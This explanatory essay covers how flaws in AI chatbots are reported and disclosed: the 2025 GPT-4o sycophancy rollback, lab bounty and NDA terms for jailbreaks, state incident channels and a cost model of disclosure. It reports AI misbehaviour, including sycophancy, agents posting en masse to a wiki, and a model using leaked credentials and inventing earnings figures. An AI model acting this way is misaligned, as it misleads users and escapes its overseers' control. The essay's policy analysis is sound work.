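OpenAI has documented one behavioural flaw unusually well. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it was too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

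Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't explicitly made sycophancy part of this testing, and some of the testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy either, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users.

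The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

User feedback had probably helped cause the problem. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so training on their clicks can make a model more agreeable. OpenAI also used the clicks as one measure in its A/B tests, so the same preference could make a more sycophantic model look like an improvement.

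OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It hadn't announced the change in advance, because it expected the difference to be subtle. Users noticed anyway, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, describes their complaints that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday it could see something was wrong.

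Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That first change came roughly two days after the update had reached everyone, and the episode lasted about five days.

It's harder to say how much the public complaints contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". Its longer account mentions user feedback alongside internal signals, but doesn't separate public posts from clicks and private messages. The complaints probably mattered, since the numbers OpenAI had before the launch were favorable. But the two accounts don't show whether OpenAI would have acted more slowly without the complaints.

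The speed of the withdrawal complicates the claim that behavioural flaws have no discrete fix. This one did, because it arrived with an update and OpenAI could restore the version before it. A chatbot that has endorsed delusions in every version has no better version to restore, and someone would have to train the habit out of it. (Whether people should publish such flaws immediately is a separate question.)

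OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when the metrics are good, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let more users test models before release, in some cases through an optional early phase. These measures should help OpenAI notice the next flaw of this kind, but they don't guarantee a reply to someone who has carefully documented one.

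### OpenAI's framework for publishing incidents

Sometimes a lab already knows what its models have done, and outsiders need the report. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective showed that OpenAI's agents had been writing to a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

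OpenAI officials knew about the episode and decided not to disclose it, according to *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. OpenAI explained that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already described. OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public.

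The day after the researchers published, OpenAI said it would write rules for disclosing such cases. It released them on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six incident reports. In one incident, a model that had been asked for earnings figures used credentials that someone had accidentally exposed online, still couldn't get the figures, and made them up. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

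*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new disclosure process. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams review and assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, usually of complex cases that involve other organisations, take longer and have no stated time limit. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal, security and disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

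These deadlines are much firmer than any OpenAI has set for answering people who report jailbreaks through its feedback form. They could also lead to cases being published much sooner, since the earliest of the six dated from October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI published it. But OpenAI still decides what counts as misalignment and when a case is ready. It hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

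Only employees have the right to flag a case or to appeal. An outsider could send evidence through the usual channels and hope that an employee flags it, but would have no right to object if nobody did. The Nightingale Collective did influence the framework, but by publishing its findings.

Our finder's evidence might not fit the framework anyway. According to Rai, future reports will cover unauthorised actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight and failures of existing safety measures. A jailbreak could perhaps count as a failed safety measure, but the first six cases all involve things models did without anyone attacking them. A model agreeing with delusions doesn't clearly belong in any of the four categories.

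### Reporting to the state

Someone whose report to a lab gets no result can also report to the state of California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, required the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Cal OES accepts these reports confidentially through an online portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A report must include the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

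Few of the problems people notice will qualify. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count.

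A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain actions by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

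None of our finder's three discoveries would count as an incident as it stands. The leaked conversations don't involve the model's weights. The delusions might contribute to someone's death, but a chatbot that agrees with one user too readily hasn't obviously escaped anyone's control, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Even a universal jailbreak that produced working instructions for a chemical weapon wouldn't be an incident until someone had used them and caused harm on that scale. Had the law been in force, it probably wouldn't have covered the jailbreak Barton-Cooper sent to xAI.

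Only the fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, requires no injury or damage, and outsiders will rarely see it happen. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and members of the public often can't check how many operations were used to train a model.

A high threshold keeps trivial complaints away from an emergency office, but it also means that the state's channel is mostly for harm that has already happened, whereas people who report jailbreaks are usually trying to prevent harm. CalMatters (2025) reports criticism that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and discrimination, which people are much more likely to encounter.

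A report from the public that qualifies may still go unread. The office must review incident reports from developers, but the law says only that it "may" review reports from the public. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law sets no deadline for answering a member of the public and doesn't require the office to pass their report to the developer.

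Large developers must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise serious concerns internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a way for everyone else to contact it, but the law doesn't require a reply.

The public won't see the reports either, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The summary need not include reports from the public that the office chose not to review.

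New York will have a similar channel. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must let both developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk and ask for the same four pieces of information in a report. The new office can also make rules, so it could explain to the public what a useful report looks like. The state's attorney general enforces the Act, and private individuals cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

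## What may a person publish after reporting an issue?

People who report a security vulnerability to a lab can usually publish it once the lab agrees, but those who report a universal jailbreak through a biology programme may have to keep it confidential permanently, even after the lab has fixed it. For other jailbreaks, and for behavioural flaws such as a chatbot agreeing with delusions, the reporting policies often don't specify whether the reporter may publish.

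A reporter might want to know whether she may say publicly that a flaw exists, describe it after it is fixed, tell another lab, tell a government, or publish if the lab never replies. The answers can differ even between two programmes at the same lab.

### Where reporters keep most of the control

Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has unusually open terms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA and can publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Reporters may also disclose the jailbreak to other companies whose models it affects.

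Their description doesn't cover what a reporter may say before the agreed date, whether she may tell a government, or what happens if Anthropic never answers. Without an NDA, she hasn't signed any special promise to keep the finding from a government, but the channel runs on HackerOne, which has its own disclosure rules.

Google's terms are arguably more open still, although its bounties exclude jailbreaks. Google's 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* asks for "reasonable notice" before anyone publishes an AI bug, as with any other bug. Google's slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence", and it doesn't try to control which issues people disclose or how. It often comments on drafts that reporters share with it.

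Someone who publishes too early mainly risks losing the reward. Under Google's bounty rules as of February 2025, a report usually didn't qualify if the finder published it before Google had a chance to fix the bug, or privately told third parties for any purpose other than fixing it. Telling another lab so it can fix its own product therefore looks acceptable, as does telling a government agency that helps get bugs fixed.

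"Reasonable notice" has no fixed length, but Google's own practice strongly suggests 90 days. When Google finds a vulnerability in another company's product, it publishes the details after 90 days, or sooner if a fix comes out. It calls on all researchers to adopt deadlines, and "expects to be held to the same standard". Someone who had heard nothing from Google for 90 days could publish and cite Google's own policy.

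Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* ties its AI bounty to coordinated disclosure. Under Microsoft's definition of that term, a finder can publish the details of a flaw once Microsoft has had a chance to offer a remedy. The definition covers only the details, so she could probably say before then that the flaw exists. If Microsoft never replied, she would have to judge when it had had enough time.

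### Where the lab has to agree first

In its security policy, Anthropic "fully" supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks to coordinate the timing. But in the same clause, it tells them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to a third party or the public until Anthropic gives them written notice. The policy sets no deadline for that notice, so researchers may have to wait indefinitely to publish.

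This policy makes an exception for other affected labs but not for governments. Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services, and it asks finders to report separately to each company affected. If our finder's route into other people's conversations also worked at OpenAI, she could tell OpenAI about its own flaw immediately. But she would need written notice before telling CISA about Anthropic's flaw, because the policy treats a government like any other third party.

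Anthropic repeats these terms in its public bounty, and also tells reporters to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. The two sets of rules are hard to reconcile. Version 1.3 of HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, dated 27 July 2026, allows a reporter to publish as a "last resort" if the company has gone 180 days without responding to her formal request and she has followed up at least once every 30 days. This doesn't apply if the programme's own policy prohibits publication. Anthropic's demand for written confirmation could well count as a prohibition, so anyone who relied on the 180-day rule would be taking a risk.

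HackerOne has also narrowed its last-resort right to publish. *The Disclosure Gap* (binreaper, 2026) quotes an earlier version, under which a reporter could publish if the company had been "unable or unwilling" to give a timeline for 180 days. The current version applies only if the company hasn't responded at all, so a company can apparently keep a report private by answering "not yet" every few months. A reporter also can't request publication until the company has closed the report, so if the company never reads it, the 180 days may never begin. binreaper, an independent researcher who takes part in bounties on five platforms and harshly criticizes all of them, found no comparable right on the other four.

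OpenAI used to be stricter about disclosing security vulnerabilities. TechTarget reported in 2023 that OpenAI's bug bounty programme forbade researchers from publicly disclosing what they submitted. By November 2025, OpenAI was asking them to keep the details confidential until its security team authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving a report. If OpenAI misses that target, reporters can ask about the delay, but the missed target doesn't entitle them to publish.

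In its policy on CVE IDs, the catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) similarly asks reporters not to share details while it works on a fix, and then to agree a timeline with it. It also promises to treat the report as confidential, apart from sharing it with "relevant partners".

OpenAI's bounty page also adopts the standard terms of Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts it. Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, every submission is confidential unless the programme states otherwise. Reporters need written approval to share confidential information with any third party, with no exception for governments or other labs, and they assign their rights in their findings to Bugcrowd. If a programme's wording is ambiguous, Bugcrowd presumes that nobody may publish. OpenAI's own rules take precedence in a conflict, so the 90-day aim still applies, but Bugcrowd's terms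 govern anything OpenAI's rules don't cover.

Bugcrowd's terms can also apply to people who report jailbreaks, because they cover out-of-scope submissions. Suppose our finder missed the warning in capitals on OpenAI's page and sent her jailbreak through the bounty. OpenAI would reject it and pay her nothing, but she would still have agreed to keep it confidential. Bugcrowd advises anyone who wants to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope finding to report it directly to the company.

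A person reporting a jailbreak would find very little about publication. Anthropic's invitation to report jailbreaks by email doesn't mention when people may publish them. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and refers people to "dedicated channels". A cautious reporter might follow the security rules anyway and wait for permission, while another might reason that she has promised nothing and can publish when she likes. Neither is obviously misreading the policies, so a lab that wants people to wait should probably tell them.

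### The biology programmes

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part in it. The NDA bars them from disclosing almost anything else without Anthropic's permission, including jailbreaks ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models and the names of other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish the data that participants submit, so it could write a paper about a jailbreak that the person who found it isn't allowed to mention.

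OpenAI's rule is shorter but similarly broad. Its NDA covers all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications. Because it covers communications, a participant couldn't publish an email from OpenAI explaining why it had rejected their finding.

Neither lab lists an exception for governments or other labs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it legally ambiguous whether a participant could tell a second lab about a jailbreak that also works on that lab's models. Anthropic's ban looks fairly plain, since participants may not disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without express consent. This ban is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to security researchers that it will never restrict reports to other companies. Participants' contracts may contain exceptions that these short public summaries leave out.

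The NDAs bind only the people who sign them, so before she applies, our finder should decide whether she wants to publish. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's programme, advises anyone who intends any form of public disclosure to stay out of private programmes.

In the table, "not stated" means that the published terms don't cover the question or, for the cyber channel, that Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't address it. The OpenAI security row is based on the bounty page from November 2025.

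| Programme | Say that a flaw exists? | Describe it after the fix? | Tell another lab? | Tell a government? | Publish if the lab never replies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Not stated | Yes, once timing is coordinated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, bounties | Yes, after reasonable notice | Yes | Apparently, to get it fixed | Apparently, to get it fixed | Apparently, after reasonable notice |
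| Microsoft, bounties | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, as there is no deadline |
| Anthropic, security vulnerabilities | Only after written notice | Yes, after written notice | Yes, about the other lab's own flaw | Only after written notice | No, unless HackerOne's last resort applies |
| OpenAI, security bounty | Probably only once authorised | Yes, once authorised | Only once authorised | Only once authorised | No |
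| Anthropic, jailbreaks sent by email | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, biology | Only with consent | Only with consent | Only with consent | Only with consent | No |
| OpenAI, biology | No, under the NDA | No, under the NDA | No exception stated | No exception stated | No exception stated |

### When the lab is the one reporting

Anthropic and OpenAI also report vulnerabilities that their models find in other people's software. When they do, both labs keep rights that they don't give to people who report issues to them.

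*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out detailed rules for Anthropic's new limits of 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for the rest. A maintainer (someone who looks after a piece of software) who is making progress on a fix can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the bug, the limit is seven days, with a possible seven more. After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the bug to an outside coordinator and to publish when the original limit runs out.

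Suppose Anthropic reports a serious bug to a small software company on 1 February 2027 and hears nothing. It would turn to a coordinator around 16 February and publish around 3 March. If our finder reports a serious bug to Anthropic on the same day and also hears nothing, Anthropic's policy sets no date when she may publish. HackerOne's last resort, if it applied, wouldn't let her publish before the end of July.

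OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline for publishing, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. But it reserves the right to publish without consent in some cases, such as when attackers are exploiting the flaw, when the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence", or when the two sides disagree about how severe the flaw is. It can also report the flaw to CISA or to a response team such as CERT/CC without the vendor's consent. OpenAI's bounty rules give none of these rights to people who report flaws to OpenAI.

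OpenAI also generally avoids bug bounties when it reports flaws to others. It doesn't explain why, but avoiding them means it doesn't have to accept confidentiality terms like those in its own bounty.

The labs' rules on revealing that a flaw exists look strict compared with what bug finders in the industry do. Since July 2025, Google's Project Zero has published the vendor's name, the product and the disclosure deadline within a week of reporting a bug (Schneier 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Anthropic runs a public dashboard of bugs it has found in other people's software. An entry can show a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of a report that is still hidden, so anyone who later sees the report can check that it matches.

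Attackers can learn something from an announcement even if it gives no details. They learn where to start looking if they read "There is a way to read other users' conversations", but much less from "Somebody has jailbroken this chatbot", since most would already assume that.

The labs could defend some of the difference between their two sets of rules. Their outbound policies cover ordinary software, so they can fairly be compared with how the labs treat reports of security vulnerabilities, but less fairly with the biology NDAs. Both labs also have a person check each finding before it goes out, whereas a stranger's report may be wrong. Even so, a mistaken report is a reason to reply and explain the mistake, and a deadline would still leave time for that.

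Some of the maintainers who get Anthropic's reports are volunteers, and they may have to wait for thousands of users to install a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI should be able to fix problems faster, because they have paid security teams and run their chatbots on their own servers. If 30 days is a reasonable limit for a volunteer, it's hard to see why a lab should have no limit.

### Is indefinite silence justified?

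The labs explain their biology NDAs only briefly. Anthropic's stated purpose is "to protect Program confidentiality", which more or less restates the rule. OpenAI gives a proper reason for keeping security vulnerabilities secret, because doing so can protect users until there is a fix, but that reason doesn't justify secrecy afterwards.

There are better reasons to restrict publication. If someone publishes a working jailbreak for biology before the lab has blocked it, anyone can use it to ask for dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that a powerful jailbreak isn't safe to post openly. The model's answers can also stay dangerous after the fix. Attack code for a program becomes much less useful once everyone has installed the patch, but instructions for making a pathogen are just as useful after the lab has repaired its filters.

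The jailbreak itself may also remain useful to attackers after it is blocked, because they could study the prompt and look for a variation that still works. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks accounts for secrecy by giving a technique a discoverability score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the full score if it is already public.

The test questions need protection for a different reason. If they leaked, people could write prompts that worked on those questions and little else, and the lab could no longer tell whether a jailbreak was universal. It would have to write new questions, and couldn't easily compare their results with earlier ones.

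All of this supports keeping prompts, answers, questions and the workings of the filters secret. It is a much weaker reason to hide that someone got past a lab's safeguards in March and that the lab fixed the problem in May. Outsiders could use that information to judge how well the safeguards work, and it would hardly help an attacker.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the NDAs protect the labs' reputations more than they protect the public. Labs like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and a participant who could describe a successful jailbreak might undermine that announcement. The two critics have no direct evidence that the labs wrote the NDAs so broadly for this reason, but the NDAs would hide embarrassing results whatever the motive. A lab that wanted to rebut this criticism could let participants say how many jailbreaks it had accepted and fixed.

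They propose a narrower NDA that would cover full prompts and harmful answers but let participants describe their work in general terms after a fix, or after a set period if there is no fix. Participants could also tell governments and any other labs whose models the jailbreak affects. This would meet most of the safety concerns. It might be hard to apply in borderline cases, since a skilled reader can sometimes reconstruct a jailbreak from a general description, and someone would have to decide how much detail to allow.

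Critics also argue that strict NDAs deter good testers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why testers would accept such terms in return for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps without any payment. The biology programmes offer large rewards, but OpenAI's original $25,000 was only for the first person to succeed, and smaller awards for partial wins were at its discretion. Someone could sign, work for weeks, come second, and have neither the $25,000 nor anything to publish. Such terms suit academics poorly because their careers depend on publications.

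Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology programme on the forum Hacker News were mostly critical. One commenter, who said the work was in their area of interest, thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that many jailbreakers publish on X instead, which is worse for everybody if the jailbreak is dangerous.

This is weak evidence of how many people the NDAs drive away. Forum comments come mostly from people with something to complain about, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't count the qualified testers who stayed out or the jailbreaks that appeared on X because of an NDA. Some people would also post jailbreaks for attention whatever the terms were. Still, NDAs could plausibly have these effects, and a programme that depends on volunteers with rare skills would suffer if it lost many of them.

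Anthropic's public form accepts universal jailbreaks in biology from anyone, and the company takes other jailbreaks by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they argue that a researcher who refuses permanent silence has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. Their argument is stronger against OpenAI, where such a researcher's main option is a general feedback form.

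They also think Anthropic is much more open about cyber jailbreaks than about biological ones because of outside pressure, since it needed to show a credible process after the government had acted against Fable 5. That may well be part of the reason. But Anthropic could also have a safety reason, since defenders can patch software against a cyberattack but can't protect people from a pathogen in the same way. This would justify tighter control over what participants publish about biology, but it wouldn't explain why they can't warn another lab in private.

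In May 2026, Anthropic loosened the confidentiality terms of Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies access to its Mythos model so that they can look for vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic says these partners had asked for the original terms themselves. The new terms let them share what they found with other companies, governments, the press and the public, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports. JPMorganChase, for example, could now formally warn smaller banks about flaws in software they share, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. The magazine quotes Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman: "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

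The change shows that Anthropic can revise confidentiality terms while a programme is running. It was an easier concession than opening up the biology programme would be, because Glasswing partners mostly find flaws in other companies' products.

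## When does publishing a model flaw do more good than harm?

Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it usually makes sense only if attackers already know about it and the developer would otherwise be slow to act. If no fix is coming, the decision depends on whether a warning would help users more than it would help attackers. A warning may well help users more when a chatbot agrees with their delusions, but rarely when a universal jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a weapon.

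### A small model of the choice

Suppose people who already know about a flaw use it to do *a* units of harm per day. Publication would add *b* units per day, because more people would learn to exploit it. If the finder reports the flaw privately, the developer takes *F* days to fix it. If she publishes it, bad press and angry customers force a fix in *G* days. Assume for now that the harm ends with the fix.

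Waiting then costs *aF*, and publishing at once costs (*a* + *b*)*G*. Publishing at once is better only when the second number is smaller, which works out as:

*b*/*a* < *F*/*G* − 1

As a made-up example, suppose a private report leads to a fix in 60 days and publication forces one in 10. Then *F*/*G* − 1 is 5, so publishing at once is better only if *b* is below 5*a*. If *a* is one unit of harm per day, waiting causes 60 units. Publishing causes 30 units if it adds two per day, but 210 if it adds 20 per day.

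If nobody else knows about the flaw, *a* is zero, so waiting is harmless and publishing can only make things worse. But someone who finds a flaw can seldom be sure that nobody else has. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review, reports that some people who discover jailbreaks keep them secret so that companies won't block them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

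Publishing also gains nothing if the developer would fix the flaw just as fast in private. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, so publicity could hardly have sped them up.

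The finder can also report the flaw privately and set a date on which she will publish. If the deadline makes a lab finish in 30 days instead of 60, the harm falls to 30*a* and nobody suffers *b*. If the lab ignores her and she publishes on day 60, the total is 60*a* more than if she had published on the first day. A deadline therefore makes more sense with developers who are likely to respond.

For a flaw with no fix, *F* and *G* have no end, so the formula doesn't apply. Publication still adds *b* in harm per day, but readers of the warning may avoid some harm. Publishing does more good than harm only if the harm they avoid each day exceeds *b*. That is probably true of our finder's evidence about delusions, which would help families without helping attackers. It is almost certainly not true of a jailbreak for biological weapons, because the possible victims can do very little with the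 warning.

### What economists found about software

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body such as CERT/CC, which decides how long to keep a software flaw secret, and a vendor, which decides when to release a patch. In this model, the best policy is a deadline that gives the vendor enough time to write a patch but is short enough to make it hurry. Permanent secrecy and instant publication both lead to worse results.

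Early disclosure led vendors to patch sooner, according to a study of CERT/CC's records and a second vulnerability database that Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) summarise in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* Vendors were also faster with vulnerabilities disclosed by CERT/CC. Another study mentioned in the paper found that companies lose market value when a vulnerability in their products becomes public, which gives them a motive to patch quickly. Some of the faster patching could be because CERT/CC handled more serious vulnerabilities, which vendors would have rushed to patch anyway.

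The 2006 paper tried to measure how attackers respond. Its data came from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to connect to one is suspicious. The researchers recorded traffic in nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003 and matched it to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. Attacks on secret vulnerabilities rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. Patching a public vulnerability reduced attacks, but patching an unpublished one caused a spike, probably because attackers could learn from the patch where to look.

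There is only thin evidence for the fall in attacks after publication, which seems to favour publishing early. Only 38 of the 328 vulnerabilities were secret at the start, and only five at the end. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and an attacker who knows of a valuable secret vulnerability would probably save it for a chosen target.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares vulnerabilities that finders disclosed in full with ones they disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. This doesn't contradict the honeypot study, which compared attacks before and after publication rather than two ways of publishing. Together, the two studies suggest that *b* depends heavily on how much detail the finder includes.

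AI has changed some of the conditions that made long deadlines sensible. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that deadlines like those in the 2008 model work when attackers don't yet know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before someone else finds it, and attackers need a long time to turn a patch into a working attack. They think AI is weakening all three conditions, much as Project Zero argued when it shortened its deadlines, and report that turning a patch into an attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks. In the small model, this means *a* starts higher and grows faster, so each day of waiting does more harm.

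*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* supports the same conclusion. In its model, disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers need few resources to search for unknown flaws. If they need many, disclosure reveals flaws they might never have found.

Landolt and colleagues propose restoring defenders' lead by giving them each new AI model before attackers can use it. Before Claude Mythos Preview's public release, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The paper's calculations support this kind of head start, but they rely on estimates of attackers' and defenders' abilities from a panel of language models, so the exact results deserve some caution.

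### Where models differ from software

These studies are about ordinary software, and some of their assumptions are too pessimistic for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers. In the 2006 paper, the chance that a random attack succeeds is *n*(1 − *θ*), where *n* is the share of systems with the flaw and *θ* is the share of users who have patched. With ordinary software, *θ* rises slowly as people install the patch, but a lab can raise it to 1 almost at once. The lab also doesn't have to give attackers a patch to analyse, and both differences are reasons to wait before publishing.

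Other assumptions are too optimistic. In the 2006 paper, *n* falls after publication because warned users take precautions. But *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that a jailbreak's victims are often the general public. Unlike a company that can disconnect a vulnerable server, they can't opt out of a cyberattack that somebody else planned with a chatbot. They also can't punish the lab by taking their business elsewhere, so publication may force a fix more slowly than it would for a product that harms its own customers.

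A fix may also be incomplete. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). A determined attacker can therefore switch to another jailbreak, which reduces the benefit of both waiting for a fix and using publicity to force one.

Sometimes a lab doesn't want to fix the flaw. The Spokesman-Review describes a loophole that was still open weeks after the security company LayerX reported it to Anthropic. Closing it might have stopped some hackers from using Claude to attack networks, but it could also have stopped companies from testing their own defences. A deadline won't speed up a fix that the lab believes would do more harm than the flaw. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, expects a large number of attacks to force labs to rethink.

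### How Transluce decides

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has turned many of these considerations into rules. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (27 August 2026) covers flaws that its own staff find during evaluations. The policy doesn't bind labs or outside reporters, but our finder could use its tests. Transluce designed it to meet an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires independent evaluators to publish a disclosure policy.

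Transluce sorts flaws into "security vulnerabilities" and "behavioral flaws". Its first category is wider than the usual meaning of the term. A flaw belongs there if Transluce can reproduce it and three other things are true:

- It is clearly defined and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it to do concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
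- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

The first category covers ordinary security vulnerabilities and a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and serious failures involving cyberattacks or biology. The second, behavioural flaws, covers most other problems with a model's behaviour or safeguards. Transluce's examples include sycophancy, deception, manipulation, hate speech and poor handling of mental health. Our finder's leaked conversations would fall into the first category and the delusions into the second. Where her jailbreak belongs would depend on how widely it worked and what it produced.

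Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before publishing it. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of notifying the developer. It waits longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. For a hosted chatbot, 60 days seems generous, given that OpenAI took one day to fix the problems CAISI found.

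Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability is hard to apply to universal jailbreaks. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, but the definition also requires a feasible fix, and a lab may be able to block only the particular prompt it received. The 60-day limit makes sense if blocking that prompt counts as a fix. Otherwise, the jailbreak arguably doesn't meet the definition, even though it may be among the most dangerous things Transluce finds.

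For behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, and whether the developer is likely to fix it during a reasonable notice period. It also considers whether keeping the flaw private in the meantime would help or harm the public, since publishing it might help people choose safer products without helping attackers much.

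These questions closely match the small model. The first two are about whether *F* exists and how long it is, and the last compares *b* with the harm that warned users avoid. They also show why a feasible fix doesn't always justify silence. OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o after the flattery episode, but users who complained in public gave attackers nothing useful and may have saved somebody from bad advice.

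Flaws involving extremism are harder to judge. A report that one chatbot is unusually willing to write extremist propaganda would warn parents and schools, but it would also show propagandists which chatbot to use. Transluce's tests give a reporter factors to weigh but don't settle whether to publish, and Transluce weighs those factors itself. Giving the developer a few days' notice might still be sensible for a flaw that involves no attacker, because the developer could point out a mistake in the evidence before publication.

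Transluce also allows itself several exceptions. It may withhold dangerous information, which it defines as information that would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit if disclosed. It may keep back some of the prompts that reveal a flaw, to check later whether the developer has fixed the broader problem or only blocked the published examples. It may remove personal information. If it has signed an NDA to get special access to a system, it will try to follow the spirit of the policy within the terms of the contract.

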